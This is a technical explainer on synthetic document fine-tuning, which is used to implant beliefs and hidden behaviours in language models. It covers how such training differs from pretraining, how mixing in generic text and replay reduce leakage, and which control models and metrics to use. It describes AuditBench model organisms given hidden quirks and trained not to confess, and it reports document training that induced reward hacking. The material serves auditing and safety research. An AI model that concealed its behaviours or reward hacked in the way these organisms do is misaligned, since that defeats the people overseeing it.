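# Making synthetic document fine-tuning resemble pretraining by mixing, replay and dilution

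## Synthetic document fine-tuning and how it differs from pretraining

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is a method for changing what a language model believes, or how it tends to behave, by training it further on documents written by another language model. The documents look like ordinary web text, such as news reports, textbook pages and forum posts, and they all treat a chosen claim as true. AI safety researchers use SDF for several purposes, including studying whether a certain kind of text in a model's pretraining data would have given the model a certain disposition. They can use SDF to answer that question only to the extent that late training on a small, dense set of documents resembles exposure during pretraining. The two differ in several respects, and researchers have tried various adjustments to make them more similar.

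### Basic terms

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, it learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, often trillions of tokens. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. Mid-training continues the same next-token training, usually on a smaller and more selective corpus. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, first through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations and usually also through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards answers that score well.

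The training program processes documents in small groups called batches. After each batch, it shifts the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, to make that text a little more probable. The learning rate sets the size of the shift, and an epoch is one full pass through the training set. Because large models have billions of weights, researchers often leave them fixed and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. For a weight matrix $W$, they learn two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and use $W + BA$ (up to a scaling factor). The rank of $BA$, often 64 or less, limits how complicated the change can be.

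### What the experiment is for

To test whether some kind of text produces a disposition, a researcher writes documents of that kind, trains a model on them and looks for the disposition. If it appears, natural documents with the same content could have caused it too. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) applied this test to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The training documents discussed whether Anthropic's assistant, Claude, tends to reward hack, but contained no demonstrations of it. Training on them could raise or lower the model's own rate of reward hacking. The paper presents this work as preliminary, but it illustrates the argument that because descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour, descriptions in a pretraining corpus might do so too.

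Synthetic document fine-tuning can give misleading evidence about the effects of similar documents in pretraining, in two ways. Concentrated training on the documents at the end of training may produce a disposition that the same text would never have produced if scattered through a huge corpus. Or the disposition may arise only when post-training acts on a model that already holds the belief, in which case adding the documents at the end will not produce it.

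*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) argues that putting the documents into pretraining is expensive because nobody can measure the effect of a changed corpus until after a full post-training run. Every revision of the documents therefore means repeating the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The common shortcut is to train a finished assistant on the documents instead.

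### From a claim to a training corpus

Most current work follows the pipeline that Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) set out in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They start with a universe context, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In one of their test cases, this is a world where bakers preheat the oven to 450°F and put frozen butter in the batter. From this description they extract key facts, short statements that together summarise the belief. For each key fact, a language model lists types of online document that might mention it and expands each type into more specific document ideas. It then writes several documents for each idea, using the universe context to keep them consistent with one another. Finally, a model critiques and revises every document.

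The branching turns a short description into a large corpus. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports using 75 document types per key fact, 40 ideas per type, and 1 to 10 documents per idea. That gives 3,000 ideas per key fact and, if all counts from 1 to 10 are equally likely, about 16,500 documents.

Training uses the pretraining objective. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the sum of the negative log-probabilities the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The text is not divided into a user's question and an answer. Wang and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents for one epoch, and for open-weight models they mostly used a LoRA of rank 64 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

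Researchers tuned this pipeline to instill lasting beliefs, a different goal from making the corpus resemble pretraining data. Wang and colleagues found that revising the documents strengthened belief, although model graders rated the revised documents as less realistic than the first drafts. They later traced much of the gain to a bug that had made the drafts abnormally poor; with the bug fixed, revision still helps, but less. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the factors separately and found that consistency with the universe context and direct reinforcement of the claim mattered a good deal, while realism mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none.

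### What the training achieves

Wang and colleagues use "belief" loosely to mean behaviour consistent with a claim across a wide range of contexts. They implanted false events from after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data ends), false events from before it, and egregious falsehoods. On direct questions, the trained models mostly gave answers that matched the implanted version. The strictest test presented the true and false descriptions side by side and had the model reason about which was more likely. Scores for belief in the false version fell steadily on this test as the claims became less plausible. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem, but identified the inverse square law as correct when given both.

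As a check, they also trained on real news documents about events after the knowledge cutoff, using the same number of tokens as in the synthetic set. The model learned the events about as well from the synthetic documents, which is good evidence that machine-written text can replace human-written text as teaching material. The check does not test how the difference in timing from pretraining matters, because the model saw both sets late and in concentrated form.

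Slocum and colleagues tested how closely implanted facts resemble knowledge from pretraining. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight assistant. The models applied these beliefs even to distantly related questions. For example, a model taught the false baking temperature used it when estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Models also kept most of the beliefs after a warning that they had just learned something false, and after a four-turn debate against a second model, but they often dropped beliefs that came only from a system prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar gap between 25 SDF models and a model trained to adopt whatever facts its prompt contains, which dropped them when challenged. The main failure in Slocum and colleagues' experiments was with egregious falsehoods,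 which models often abandoned under scrutiny.

The evidence from inside the model is more mixed. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classed most implanted falsehoods as true. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 to classify the one left out. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones, which were all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. The researchers caution that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief, since the probe may be detecting unusual wording or some other trace of the training process. They included the implanted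 true facts to control for this, but such traces are to be expected from the way SDF delivers its documents.

### Where the exposure differs

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is more concentrated than pretraining. Slocum and colleagues trained on about 20 million synthetic tokens per fact. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) starts from a checkpoint of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, that had already been trained on 2.097 trillion tokens. In a corpus of that size, 20 million tokens would be roughly one part in 100,000, but in an SDF run with no other text mixed in, they are the entire training set. When every batch concerns one subject, the model can lower its loss by making that subject more probable everywhere, and nothing else in the run penalises this. Slocum and colleagues call the resulting effect salience. In one of their examples, a model that had learned a false history of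 the ALS drug Relyvrio brought up the drug when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. The remedy is to add ordinary web or pretraining text unrelated to the claim. Slocum and colleagues added one web document for each synthetic document, and a higher ratio would reduce the synthetic share further.

*Recency.* What a model learned early in pretraining has persisted through all the training that followed, while the SDF documents are the last thing it trained on. Some of the changes they make to the weights have nothing to do with the claim, and no later text has weakened these. Slocum and colleagues also treat recency as a possible confound for their probes, citing work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues on activations that linearly encode how recently a model trained on something. The natural correction is to train the model further, either with replay (more text of the kind it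 saw earlier) or with the whole of post-training. Beliefs can persist through at least some of this. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their SDF models on transcripts of mathematical reasoning, belief did not fall.

Adding generic text makes the synthetic documents rarer but leaves them just as similar to one another, and they share much more than the claim they are meant to teach. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" across their synthetic data. Slocum and colleagues noticed that their documents used words of surprise far more often than web text does, and that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs was often enough to expose the implanted one. Training does not separate the regularities the trainers intended from the incidental ones, so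 the model learns both. Fixing this requires changing how the documents are written. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which implants the belief that a certain animal is widely loved, each document imitates one of five sources from a real pretraining corpus, including Wikipedia, PubMed abstracts and Hacker News. The request for each document also specifies where the animal comes up and how much the text says about it. Some SDF pipelines also put a document tag at the start of each document to tie the content to the tag.

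*Repetition* takes two forms. The first is training on the same documents several times, which can lead the model to memorise their wording. The usual fix is a single pass over many distinct documents, although pretraining sometimes repeats documents too, and one of the comparison models in *It's All Training* (2026) went through English Wikipedia about 17 times. The second and more unusual form is repetition of the claim itself. Thousands of documents assert it and, if the pipeline has worked, none denies it, whereas natural text on almost any subject contains doubts, errors and contradictions. Many runs also repeat the claim more than is needed for the model to recall it. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports good recall after about one million tokens, and Slocum and colleagues saw belief emerge between one and five million, although belief in their least plausible facts kept increasing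 beyond that. Stopping once the implant is strong enough for the experiment would reduce some of this extra repetition.

*Learning-rate phase.* In a typical pretraining run, the learning rate rises during a short warm-up and then declines, so large early changes have a long time to settle as the model learns other things. An SDF run starts a new schedule on weights that have already settled and trains on a single subject throughout, so a high rate can disturb much that is unrelated to the claim. Wang and colleagues use a rate of $10^{-5}$, while *Propensities Please* typically uses a constant $5 \times 10^{-4}$, fifty times as high. *Propensities Please* reports that exact settings matter little if tokens per fact and total movement of the weights stay the same, but that finding comes from experience with getting models to learn the facts and may not extend to side effects. One correction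 is to use a lower rate with a gradual warm-up. A more thorough one is to start from an intermediate pretraining checkpoint, as *From Copying to Composition* does by continuing the SmolLM2 checkpoint for a billion tokens, 3% of them synthetic in one condition.

The largest difference from pretraining is probably that SDF starts with a model that is already an assistant. The web-pretrained models in *It's All Training* could not produce valid multiple-choice answers before post-training, which suggests how much an assistant's behavior depends on that stage. Training on plain documents does nothing to maintain that behavior. The Apollo researchers found that after SDF, some models' answers trailed off into random tokens or text resembling pretraining documents. This affected between 2% and 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b and almost none from Kimi K2.5. Nutter and colleagues add that such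 models start to treat made-up entities as real, even ones the documents never mention.

Applying SDF to a finished assistant also changes the order of training. A belief learned in pretraining can influence what the model learns from post-training, but a belief added afterwards cannot. To restore the order, a researcher can train the base model on the documents and then post-train it, which is how Anthropic uses SDF in aligning Claude. Nutter and colleagues propose an approximation that takes less compute, called grafting, which adds a weight change learned on the base model to the finished assistant.

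### Two different goals

Slocum and colleagues describe the ideal as edits "akin to pretraining with an edited corpus", but they measure how often the model mentions the implanted fact where it doesn't belong. The literature often conflates the goal of a model that behaves normally apart from the implant with the separate goal of a model that acquired the implant as it would have in pretraining.

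A model can meet the first goal and fail the second. The document tag, for example, makes the model quieter by training it to raise the subject only after a particular marker, but the natural documents whose influence the experiment is supposed to reproduce have no such marker. Similarly, a grafted model may have intact capabilities, stable preferences and no stray mentions, but its post-training was finished before the belief was added. If natural documents affect a model by changing how it generalises from post-training, grafting cannot reproduce that process. Nutter and colleagues concede a version of this point when they discuss "etiological validity", the ideal that the installed behaviour should come from the same pressures, dynamics and data as in a production model. Grafting does not guarantee this.

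How much this matters depends on the use. Researchers who build a model with a hidden quirk to test whether auditors can find it mainly need the first goal, because stray mentions would reveal the quirk. The Apollo researchers sometimes wanted neither goal. Their models recalled the implanted facts when asked but did not use them during evaluations, so the researchers left out the tag, and in some runs the web text too, to make the facts more prominent. A claim about where a disposition comes from needs the second goal, and good behaviour in the finished model cannot establish that. It requires a comparison with another model trained on the same documents before post-training.

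## What to measure and which control models to train

To check whether a change to SDF has made it more like pretraining, researchers mostly look for salience artifacts, which are signs that recent training content is over-active, and for general damage to the assistant. A problem found in a single finished model could come from the synthetic documents, the extra training or the starting model, so researchers need control models to separate these causes.

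### Traces in the activations

After SDF, a model's activations shift in a consistent direction even on text that has nothing to do with the implanted claim. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured the shift by running a model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 samples of pretraining text. At the middle layer, they took the difference between the two activation vectors at each of the first five token positions and averaged it over the samples:

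$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{before}}_{j}(x_i)\right), \qquad j = 0, \dots, 4.$$

Averaging largely cancels the changes that depend on a particular text and leaves the part that is always present.

They turned this vector back into words in two ways. The first, an existing interpretability method called Patchscope, uses a prompt that pairs tokens with copies of themselves. They inserted a scaled copy of the vector at the last token and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning subject, depending on the model. The second, steering, adds a scaled copy of the vector at every position while the model answers an ordinary request, using the largest scale that keeps the text coherent. When they steered a Gemma 3 1B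 model trained on false baking facts and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it responded with something like the heading of a baking manual.

To check that they were not reading too much into these outputs, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. With the activation readings and five prompts to the models, the agent identified the broad aim for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. The best agent without the readings reached 39%, even with fifty prompts. For details, the agent with the readings scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of models, compared with 1% without them. The 91% figure is for narrow fine-tuning in general, because only 20 of the 33 were SDF models and the rest included models trained on bad advice and on a word-guessing game.

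The trace also remained readable when the researchers compared the SDF model with the pretrained base model instead of the assistant, although that difference includes everything the model learned in post-training. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace, which suggests that the shift comes from training on one narrow subject rather than from further training in general.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, in which the model lowers its loss by pushing constantly towards the subject that all the documents share. They tested this by undoing the fine-tuning along the direction of the trace while leaving the rest of it in place. The matrix $P = \bar{\delta}\bar{\delta}^{\top}/\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along the trace. At every token position they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with

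$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{before}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{after}}$$

and measured how much the loss changed. If the overfitting account is right, the replacement should raise the loss on the synthetic documents, where the push helps, and lower it on unrelated text, where it gets in the way. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with 64 other directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens of chat data.

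The loss on the synthetic documents rose clearly for all three models tested (small versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma). The loss on unrelated text fell for Qwen and Llama, as predicted, but rose slightly for Gemma, by about as much as it did with the comparison directions. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring the original values along almost any direction disrupts the model. That is plausible, but it means we can't use the Gemma result to judge whether the shift harms unrelated text.

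This test compares two different kinds of text, so it doesn't measure "overfitting" in the usual sense, where a model does worse on new examples of the kind it trained on. It supports the narrower claim that the model has learned a bias towards one subject and applies it where it doesn't belong. That claim fits the finding that mixing in generic text weakens the trace.

### Unprompted mentions

A more direct measure is how often the model brings up its training content when nothing in the prompt calls for it. The best-known count uses models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a public set of 56 language models for testing methods of uncovering hidden behaviours. Each model has one of 14 such behaviours. Half of the models were trained on example conversations and half by SDF, with 40,000 documents for each behaviour. The documents describe fictional evaluations of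 PRISM-4, an assistant made by an invented company called Nexus Research. All the models were then trained not to confess. The main set uses Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and there are matching versions of Qwen3-14B.

The SDF models in AuditBench were probably trained without any generic text. Sheshadri and colleagues list 3,000 generic conversations in the training set for the conversation-trained models but mention nothing comparable for the SDF models. Nutter and colleagues used only the synthetic documents when they repeated the SDF stage for four of the behaviours. AuditBench therefore gives a reasonable picture of unmixed SDF, but it can't show how much worse that is than a mixed run.

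Arcadia Alignment's informal note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examines these and other model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw for research. The team ran the Qwen SDF models without the system prompt that assigns them the PRISM-4 identity and collected 18,584 completions, of which 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. In a sample of 300 of these mentions, the team judged 41% to be complete non sequiturs because the prompt had no connection to AI, technology or the model's identity. If the sample is representative, about 6% of all completions brought up PRISM-4 or Nexus in response to an unrelated prompt. About half of the non sequiturs also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were documented fact. For example, when asked what inspired an author to write "this book", a model trained to flatter replied that it was PRISM-4's unusual way of communicating.

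Several commenters on the post objected to calling the models "fried". One of AuditBench's developers pointed out that all the core AuditBench results came from the Llama models, and that the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, using a new chat template that lacked thinking tags. That training probably explains why Arcadia Alignment found that one Qwen model's rate of correctly formatted thinking fell from 100% to 56%. Another commenter considered most of the evidence of damage weak, because models trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well, and the drops on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were small. In this commenter's view, the models are still about as good at being assistants as they were before, but their quirks are more salient than is ideal for an auditing test.

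These objections weaken the case for general damage but mostly do not affect the leak count. An overly salient subject is the artifact at issue here, whether or not the model is otherwise competent. The count is limited, however, because it comes from the Qwen models, whose training template was unusual, and the rate must depend heavily on the prompts. Some of Arcadia's examples are bare openings such as "Imagine a world", which leave the choice of subject to the model. A team of independent researchers replied that they had found similar leakage in many public model organisms outside AuditBench, so the problem is probably not limited to this set.

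AuditBench's results suggest that such leaks affect research. Sheshadri and colleagues had an investigator agent try to identify each model's hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs across all the models. They then gave the agent a tool that had another model write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text without chat formatting. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall and in more than 80% on the SDF models. The tool helped much less on the conversation-trained models. A method that does well on SDF models may therefore be finding leftover training text, which a model with a naturally acquired disposition might not produce.

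Almost any mention of an invented name like PRISM-4 is a leak. Real subjects like baking or drug approval also come up in ordinary conversation, so for claims about them, the useful measure is how much more often the fine-tuned model mentions the subject than the untouched model does on the same prompts.

### Reality drift and preference decisiveness

Nutter and colleagues measure reality drift with questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and compare the probabilities of the two possible endings. Because the endings differ in length, they first adjust each probability to $\tilde{P}(c) = P(c)^{1/|c|}$, where $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the ending. The model's belief that an entity $e$ is real is then

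$$b(e) = \text{average of } \frac{\tilde{P}(\text{real})}{\tilde{P}(\text{real}) + \tilde{P}(\text{not real})}$$

over seven wordings of the question and three system prompts. The entities are real (Marie Curie, penicillin), fictional (Harry Potter, the Tyrell Corporation) or made up for the test (Orrenhaus Labs). For a group $g$ of unreal entities, separation is the mean belief for real entities minus the mean belief for that group, and reality drift is the separation lost in training:

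$$\text{Sep}_g(\theta) = \bar{b}_{\text{real}} - \bar{b}_g, \qquad \text{drift}_g = \text{Sep}_g(\theta_{\text{untouched}}) - \text{Sep}_g(\theta_{\text{trained}}).$$

In one of their runs, Qwen3-14B's average belief before SDF was 92.9% for real entities and 5.5% for made-up ones, a separation of 87.4 points. After SDF, the averages were 88.8% and 55.1%, a separation of 33.7 points. The drift was $87.4 - 33.7 = 53.7$ points, nearly all of it from increased belief in made-up entities.

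Preference decisiveness concerns what the model prefers, and doesn't depend on its factual beliefs. The researchers collect 12,500 choices between pairs drawn from 500 items, in random order, and fit a utility $\mu$ to each item so that

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Decisiveness is the average of $|2P(x \succ y) - 1|$ over all pairs of items. If two utilities differ by 1, the model prefers the better item with probability 0.76, and the pair contributes 0.52. A pair on which the model is at chance contributes nothing. Training can change which items a model prefers without lowering the score, but a model that answers inconsistently will score low.

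Nutter and colleagues trained finished assistants on the synthetic documents alone, then measured the values below. Each value is an average over four AuditBench behaviours, multiplied by 100.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B, untouched | Qwen3-14B, after SDF | Llama 3.3 70B, untouched | Llama 3.3 70B, after SDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation, real from made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 78.0 | 22.6 |
| Separation, real from fictional | 84.8 | 38.6 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
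| Separation by linear probe | 30.0 | 9.7 | 28.6 | 11.1 |
| Preference decisiveness | 65.3 | 33.4 | 84.8 | 41.6 |
| Capability and tool use | 80.7 | 75.1 | 78.6 | 72.7 |

The losses in separation and decisiveness are large, and the capability average alone would hardly suggest them.

A weakness of the belief scores is that they compare two answers the model would seldom give. On most of the seven wordings, the two endings together usually held less than 5% of the model's probability. The researchers checked the scores by sampling full answers and having a judge model classify them. Both methods ranked the models very similarly, but the belief scores exaggerated belief in well-known fiction. For the Qwen SDF models, they put belief in fictional entities at 52.8%, against 30.3% from sampled answers. The figures for made-up entities were close, at 60.1% and 58.2%, so they are safer to quote.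 The linear probes also show a loss of separation, though more of it comes from real entities seeming less real.

Arcadia Alignment found that decisiveness fell in almost every model organism they tested, including models trained to play a character and models trained on harmful advice in chat format, so the drop is not specific to synthetic documents. Across ordinary models, the decisiveness score tends to rise with capability. A drop is therefore some evidence that a model has become less capable or less coherent, but it doesn't show which feature of the training was responsible.

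### Text prediction, instructions and stopping

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of $T$ tokens it is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Arcadia Alignment measured perplexity on a million tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and found that it was higher for the model organisms than for the assistants they started from. A commenter replied that perplexity is a poor measure for an instruction-tuned model, which is meant to answer people rather than continue web pages. This objection applies most to comparisons between unrelated assistants. A difference in perplexity is easier to interpret when two models start from the same assistant and differ only in the documents they were trained on.

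Perplexity can also mislead when the adjustment under test is mixing, because a model that has just trained on web text will tend to predict web text better whether or not the mixing protected anything else. The test passages should at least come from a different source than the generic text in the training set, and other measures need to confirm the perplexity result.

Instruction following is closer to an assistant's purpose. The usual test is IFEval, which uses instructions a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. In a separate experiment with false facts, Nutter and colleagues saw Qwen3-14B's IFEval score fall from 81.8 to 76.0 after SDF. The same models' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 62.1 to 29.7. Because damage can be this uneven, the tests are worth reporting separately. In another experiment, which trained all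 the model's weights instead of an adapter, the capability average after SDF equalled the control's, but the score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 82% to 3%.

A model can also fail to stop when its answer is finished. An assistant normally stops by producing a special end-of-turn token, and training on plain documents gives it no practice at this. The natural measure is the share of answers that run on past their proper end, with a length limit generous enough that long but normal answers don't count. The best available figures are the Apollo researchers' counts for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Neither Arcadia Alignment nor Nutter and colleagues report a stopping rate. A low IFEval score doesn't show that a model fails to stop, because the model could equally have lost points by ignoring a word limit.

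### The control models

Five models let researchers judge a mixed SDF run: the untouched assistant, the same assistant trained only on generic text, one trained on the synthetic documents without mixing, one trained on the mixture to the same implant strength as the unmixed model, and a reference model mid-trained on the documents before post-training.

**The untouched assistant** gives the starting point, which is needed to show that training caused a loss. Starting points can differ a lot even between closely related models, such as the Instruct and Think versions of the open model OLMo-3-32B. In Nutter and colleagues' measurements, the separation of real from made-up entities fell after SDF from 72 points to about 42 for Instruct, and from 35 to about 19 for Think. Instruct lost nearly twice as many points, though the post-SDF scores alone would make Think look much more damaged.

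**The model trained on generic text only** shows what further next-token training does regardless of content. Without it, damage from training an assistant on any plain documents could be mistaken for an effect of the implanted claim. For their mid-training experiment, Nutter and colleagues built this control by replacing each synthetic document with a passage of the same length from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, so both training sets had 27.26 million tokens. They post-trained the control model and then trained it on the synthetic documents to produce their example of ordinary SDF. But they did not train the post-trained model on generic text alone, so the collapse in mathematics could come partly from training on documents of any kind after post-training.

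**The unmixed SDF model** lets researchers test whether mixing caused an improvement. Nutter and colleagues trained their false-fact models on 10,000 synthetic documents, 5,000 pretraining documents and 5,000 instruction-following conversations. Qwen3-14B lost about 20 points of separation between real and made-up entities, compared with 56 in the unmixed AuditBench runs. This difference may not be due to the added text, because the claims, learning rate and adapter size also differed, and there was no unmixed run on the same false-fact documents. Decisiveness fell about as far in both cases, to 30.6 and 33.4.

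A mixed run that uses the same synthetic documents as an unmixed run is longer, while a mixed run of the same total length contains fewer synthetic documents. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 generic samples. This is the better choice for measuring what the generic text adds, provided that the model trained only on generic text is used to show the effect of the extra training steps.

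**The mixed model at equal implant strength** helps show whether mixing reduces side effects other than by weakening the implant. Almost anything that makes the model learn less from the documents will also reduce their side effects. When Minder and colleagues used fewer synthetic documents, both the activation trace and the model's acceptance of the false facts shrank. Nutter and colleagues also note that stronger expression often goes with more damage. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, SDF reduced separation only from 83.8 to 77.0. But belief in the implanted entities reached only 73%, against about 95% in the smaller models, so the milder damage can't be attributed to the model's size alone.

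One way to match strength is to save checkpoints during training and use the earliest one at which the stronger method reaches the weaker one's score. Nutter and colleagues did this when comparing ordinary SDF with grafting. Ordinary SDF reached the grafted models' level of belief after 25% of training for two claims and 38% for the other three. Using those checkpoints instead of the final ones lowered its average belief from 92.8 to 84.2, close to the grafted models' 81.8, but raised its decisiveness only from 30.6 to 33.1. The grafted models scored 60.1 on decisiveness, so a difference in strength explains very little of the gap on that measure. The same procedure would work for comparing mixed and unmixed runs.

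Stopping early introduces another difference between models. Nutter and colleagues' learning rate fell linearly to the end of training, so a checkpoint at 25% came before the smaller updates late in the run. This may be why separation was worse at the matched checkpoints (60.3) than at the end of training (67.4). They also tried matching models by scaling down the finished adapter, which gave a separation of 68.7. A conclusion that holds under both methods is more trustworthy than one that depends on where a single run stopped.

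A study of where a disposition comes from should match models on the disposition itself, because two models can both believe that PRISM-4 exists and still differ greatly in how much they act like it. On Llama 3.3 70B, grafted models scored slightly higher than ordinary SDF models on belief in the implanted entities (97.8 against 94.8) but much lower on showing the target behaviour (42.5 against 74.6).

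**The mid-trained reference** is the only one of the five that can show whether mixing brings a model closer to pretraining as well as reducing side effects. Nutter and colleagues built one by training the Qwen3-14B base model on a 1:1 mixture by tokens and then post-training it on about 200,000 examples. It believed in the implanted entities as firmly as the ordinary SDF model did and showed almost no reality drift. They take this as a sign that drift results from applying SDF to an already post-trained assistant.

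Earlier training may well explain the smaller drift, but the two models differed in more than timing. The reference model had generic text mixed in with its synthetic documents, while the ordinary SDF model saw only synthetic documents at that stage. The reference model also showed the target behaviour less strongly, scoring 46, compared with 66 for the ordinary SDF model and 29 for the control. Earlier training, mixing and weaker target behaviour could each have reduced the drift. Separating these effects would require training the finished assistant on mixed data and stopping when its behaviour score reached about 46, which the experiment did not do.

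## Mixing generic text into the synthetic documents

The most common way to reduce salience artifacts is to shuffle ordinary text in with the synthetic documents. Those documents stay the same and web text is almost free, so the main expense is a longer training run. Mixing makes models less likely to bring up the implanted claim where it doesn't belong. It is less certain that mixing makes the claim harder to find inside the model, because the results are inconsistent once researchers account for how strongly the claim was implanted.

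### How mixing removes a constant shift

When every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking text more likely in every context, which requires only a fixed addition to its activations. It could instead learn to do this only when the context calls for it, but nothing in an unmixed training set favours that solution.

Generic text favours a push towards baking that appears only in baking contexts. On a web page about tax law, a constant push takes probability away from the words that actually follow, so the loss rises and the update from that page weakens the push. A push limited to baking contexts does not raise the loss on that page. The model therefore has to distinguish the two kinds of text to do well on both.

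A simple calculation suggests how much generic text this takes. Imagine an ideal predictor that knows the training set contains $n_s$ synthetic and $n_g$ generic documents. After reading the opening $x$ of a document, its odds that the document is synthetic are

$$\frac{P(\text{synthetic} \mid x)}{P(\text{generic} \mid x)} = \frac{n_s}{n_g} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{synthetic})}{p(x \mid \text{generic})}.$$

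In an unmixed run $n_g$ is zero, so the prediction is always a synthetic document, whatever the opening. With one generic document for every ten synthetic ones, the odds that a document is synthetic start at 10 to 1. An opening that is 1,000 times more common in generic text lowers them to 1 to 100. With two generic documents for every synthetic one, the same opening lowers them to 1 to 2,000. On text that is clearly about something else, most of the benefit should therefore come from the first small addition of generic text.

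The first token or two of a document, however, carry little information about its subject, so the odds that it is synthetic stay close to $n_s/n_g$. Even an ideal predictor trained on equal numbers of each would give a synthetic document a probability of about one half at that point. In pretraining the corresponding odds might be 1 to 100,000. Some bias towards the implanted subject at the start of a text is therefore correct for a 1:1 training set, and adding generic text can only reduce it in proportion to the amount added. Slocum and colleagues similarly explain the bias they observed by noting that many of their documents open with the false fact, so training rewards the model for predicting it.

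A real fine-tuned model will not match this ideal closely, because it starts from weights that already predict web text well and trains for only a few thousand steps. The calculation is still useful because it predicts that a little generic text has a large effect and that a small trace remains at practical ratios, both of which appear in some of the experiments.

### Replay and forgetting

Mixing looks the same as replay, an older technique with a different purpose. Training a model on new data can overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To reduce this, people who continue a model's pretraining on a new corpus often include some of the old corpus.

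Text about anything other than baking is enough to penalise a constant push towards baking, but preventing forgetting requires text that exercises the ability at risk. Web pages exercise general text prediction but give an assistant no practice at following instructions, reasoning through a problem or ending its turn. Mixing in web pages can therefore remove the salience artifact and still damage the assistant. For example, the science scores of Nutter and colleagues' false-fact models fell by more than half despite the added text.

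Adding web text to the training data itself changes an assistant, because the ordinary next-token loss rewards it for predicting each web page better than it did before. This makes the assistant more like a predictor of web pages, which is not what its developers trained it to be. A more direct way to preserve the original behaviour is to penalise any change in the model's predictions on generic text, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

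Slocum and colleagues tried this on a small Qwen 3 model, applying the penalty only to the pretraining documents. The penalty reduced salience with little loss of belief, but only at very large weights, between 100 and 1,000, and it worked less well than putting a tag before each synthetic document. Their comparison run had neither the penalty nor any pretraining documents, so part of the improvement may have come from the documents themselves.

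### Choosing the text and its order

Exact replay requires the model's own pretraining data, which most developers of open-weight models do not publish. Researchers who work with Llama, Qwen or Gemma models usually substitute C4, a cleaned collection of pages from the Common Crawl web archive. Most large models were trained on some version of Common Crawl, so C4 is probably close to part of their pretraining data. The substitution should hardly matter for removing a constant shift, but it matters more for preventing forgetting, because a corpus of web pages may contain little of the code, mathematics or non-English text that the model was also trained on.

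The generic text can be web text, conversations or both. Web text alone usually seems to be enough to reduce stray mentions of the subject in chat. Slocum and colleagues added only web text and saw fewer stray mentions in the model's answers to questions, although a model could in principle learn to drop the subject on web pages and still bring it up in chat. The better reason to include conversations is to keep the assistant formatting its responses correctly and ending them when it should. A base model that will go through post-training afterwards does not need them, since post-training teaches the same things.

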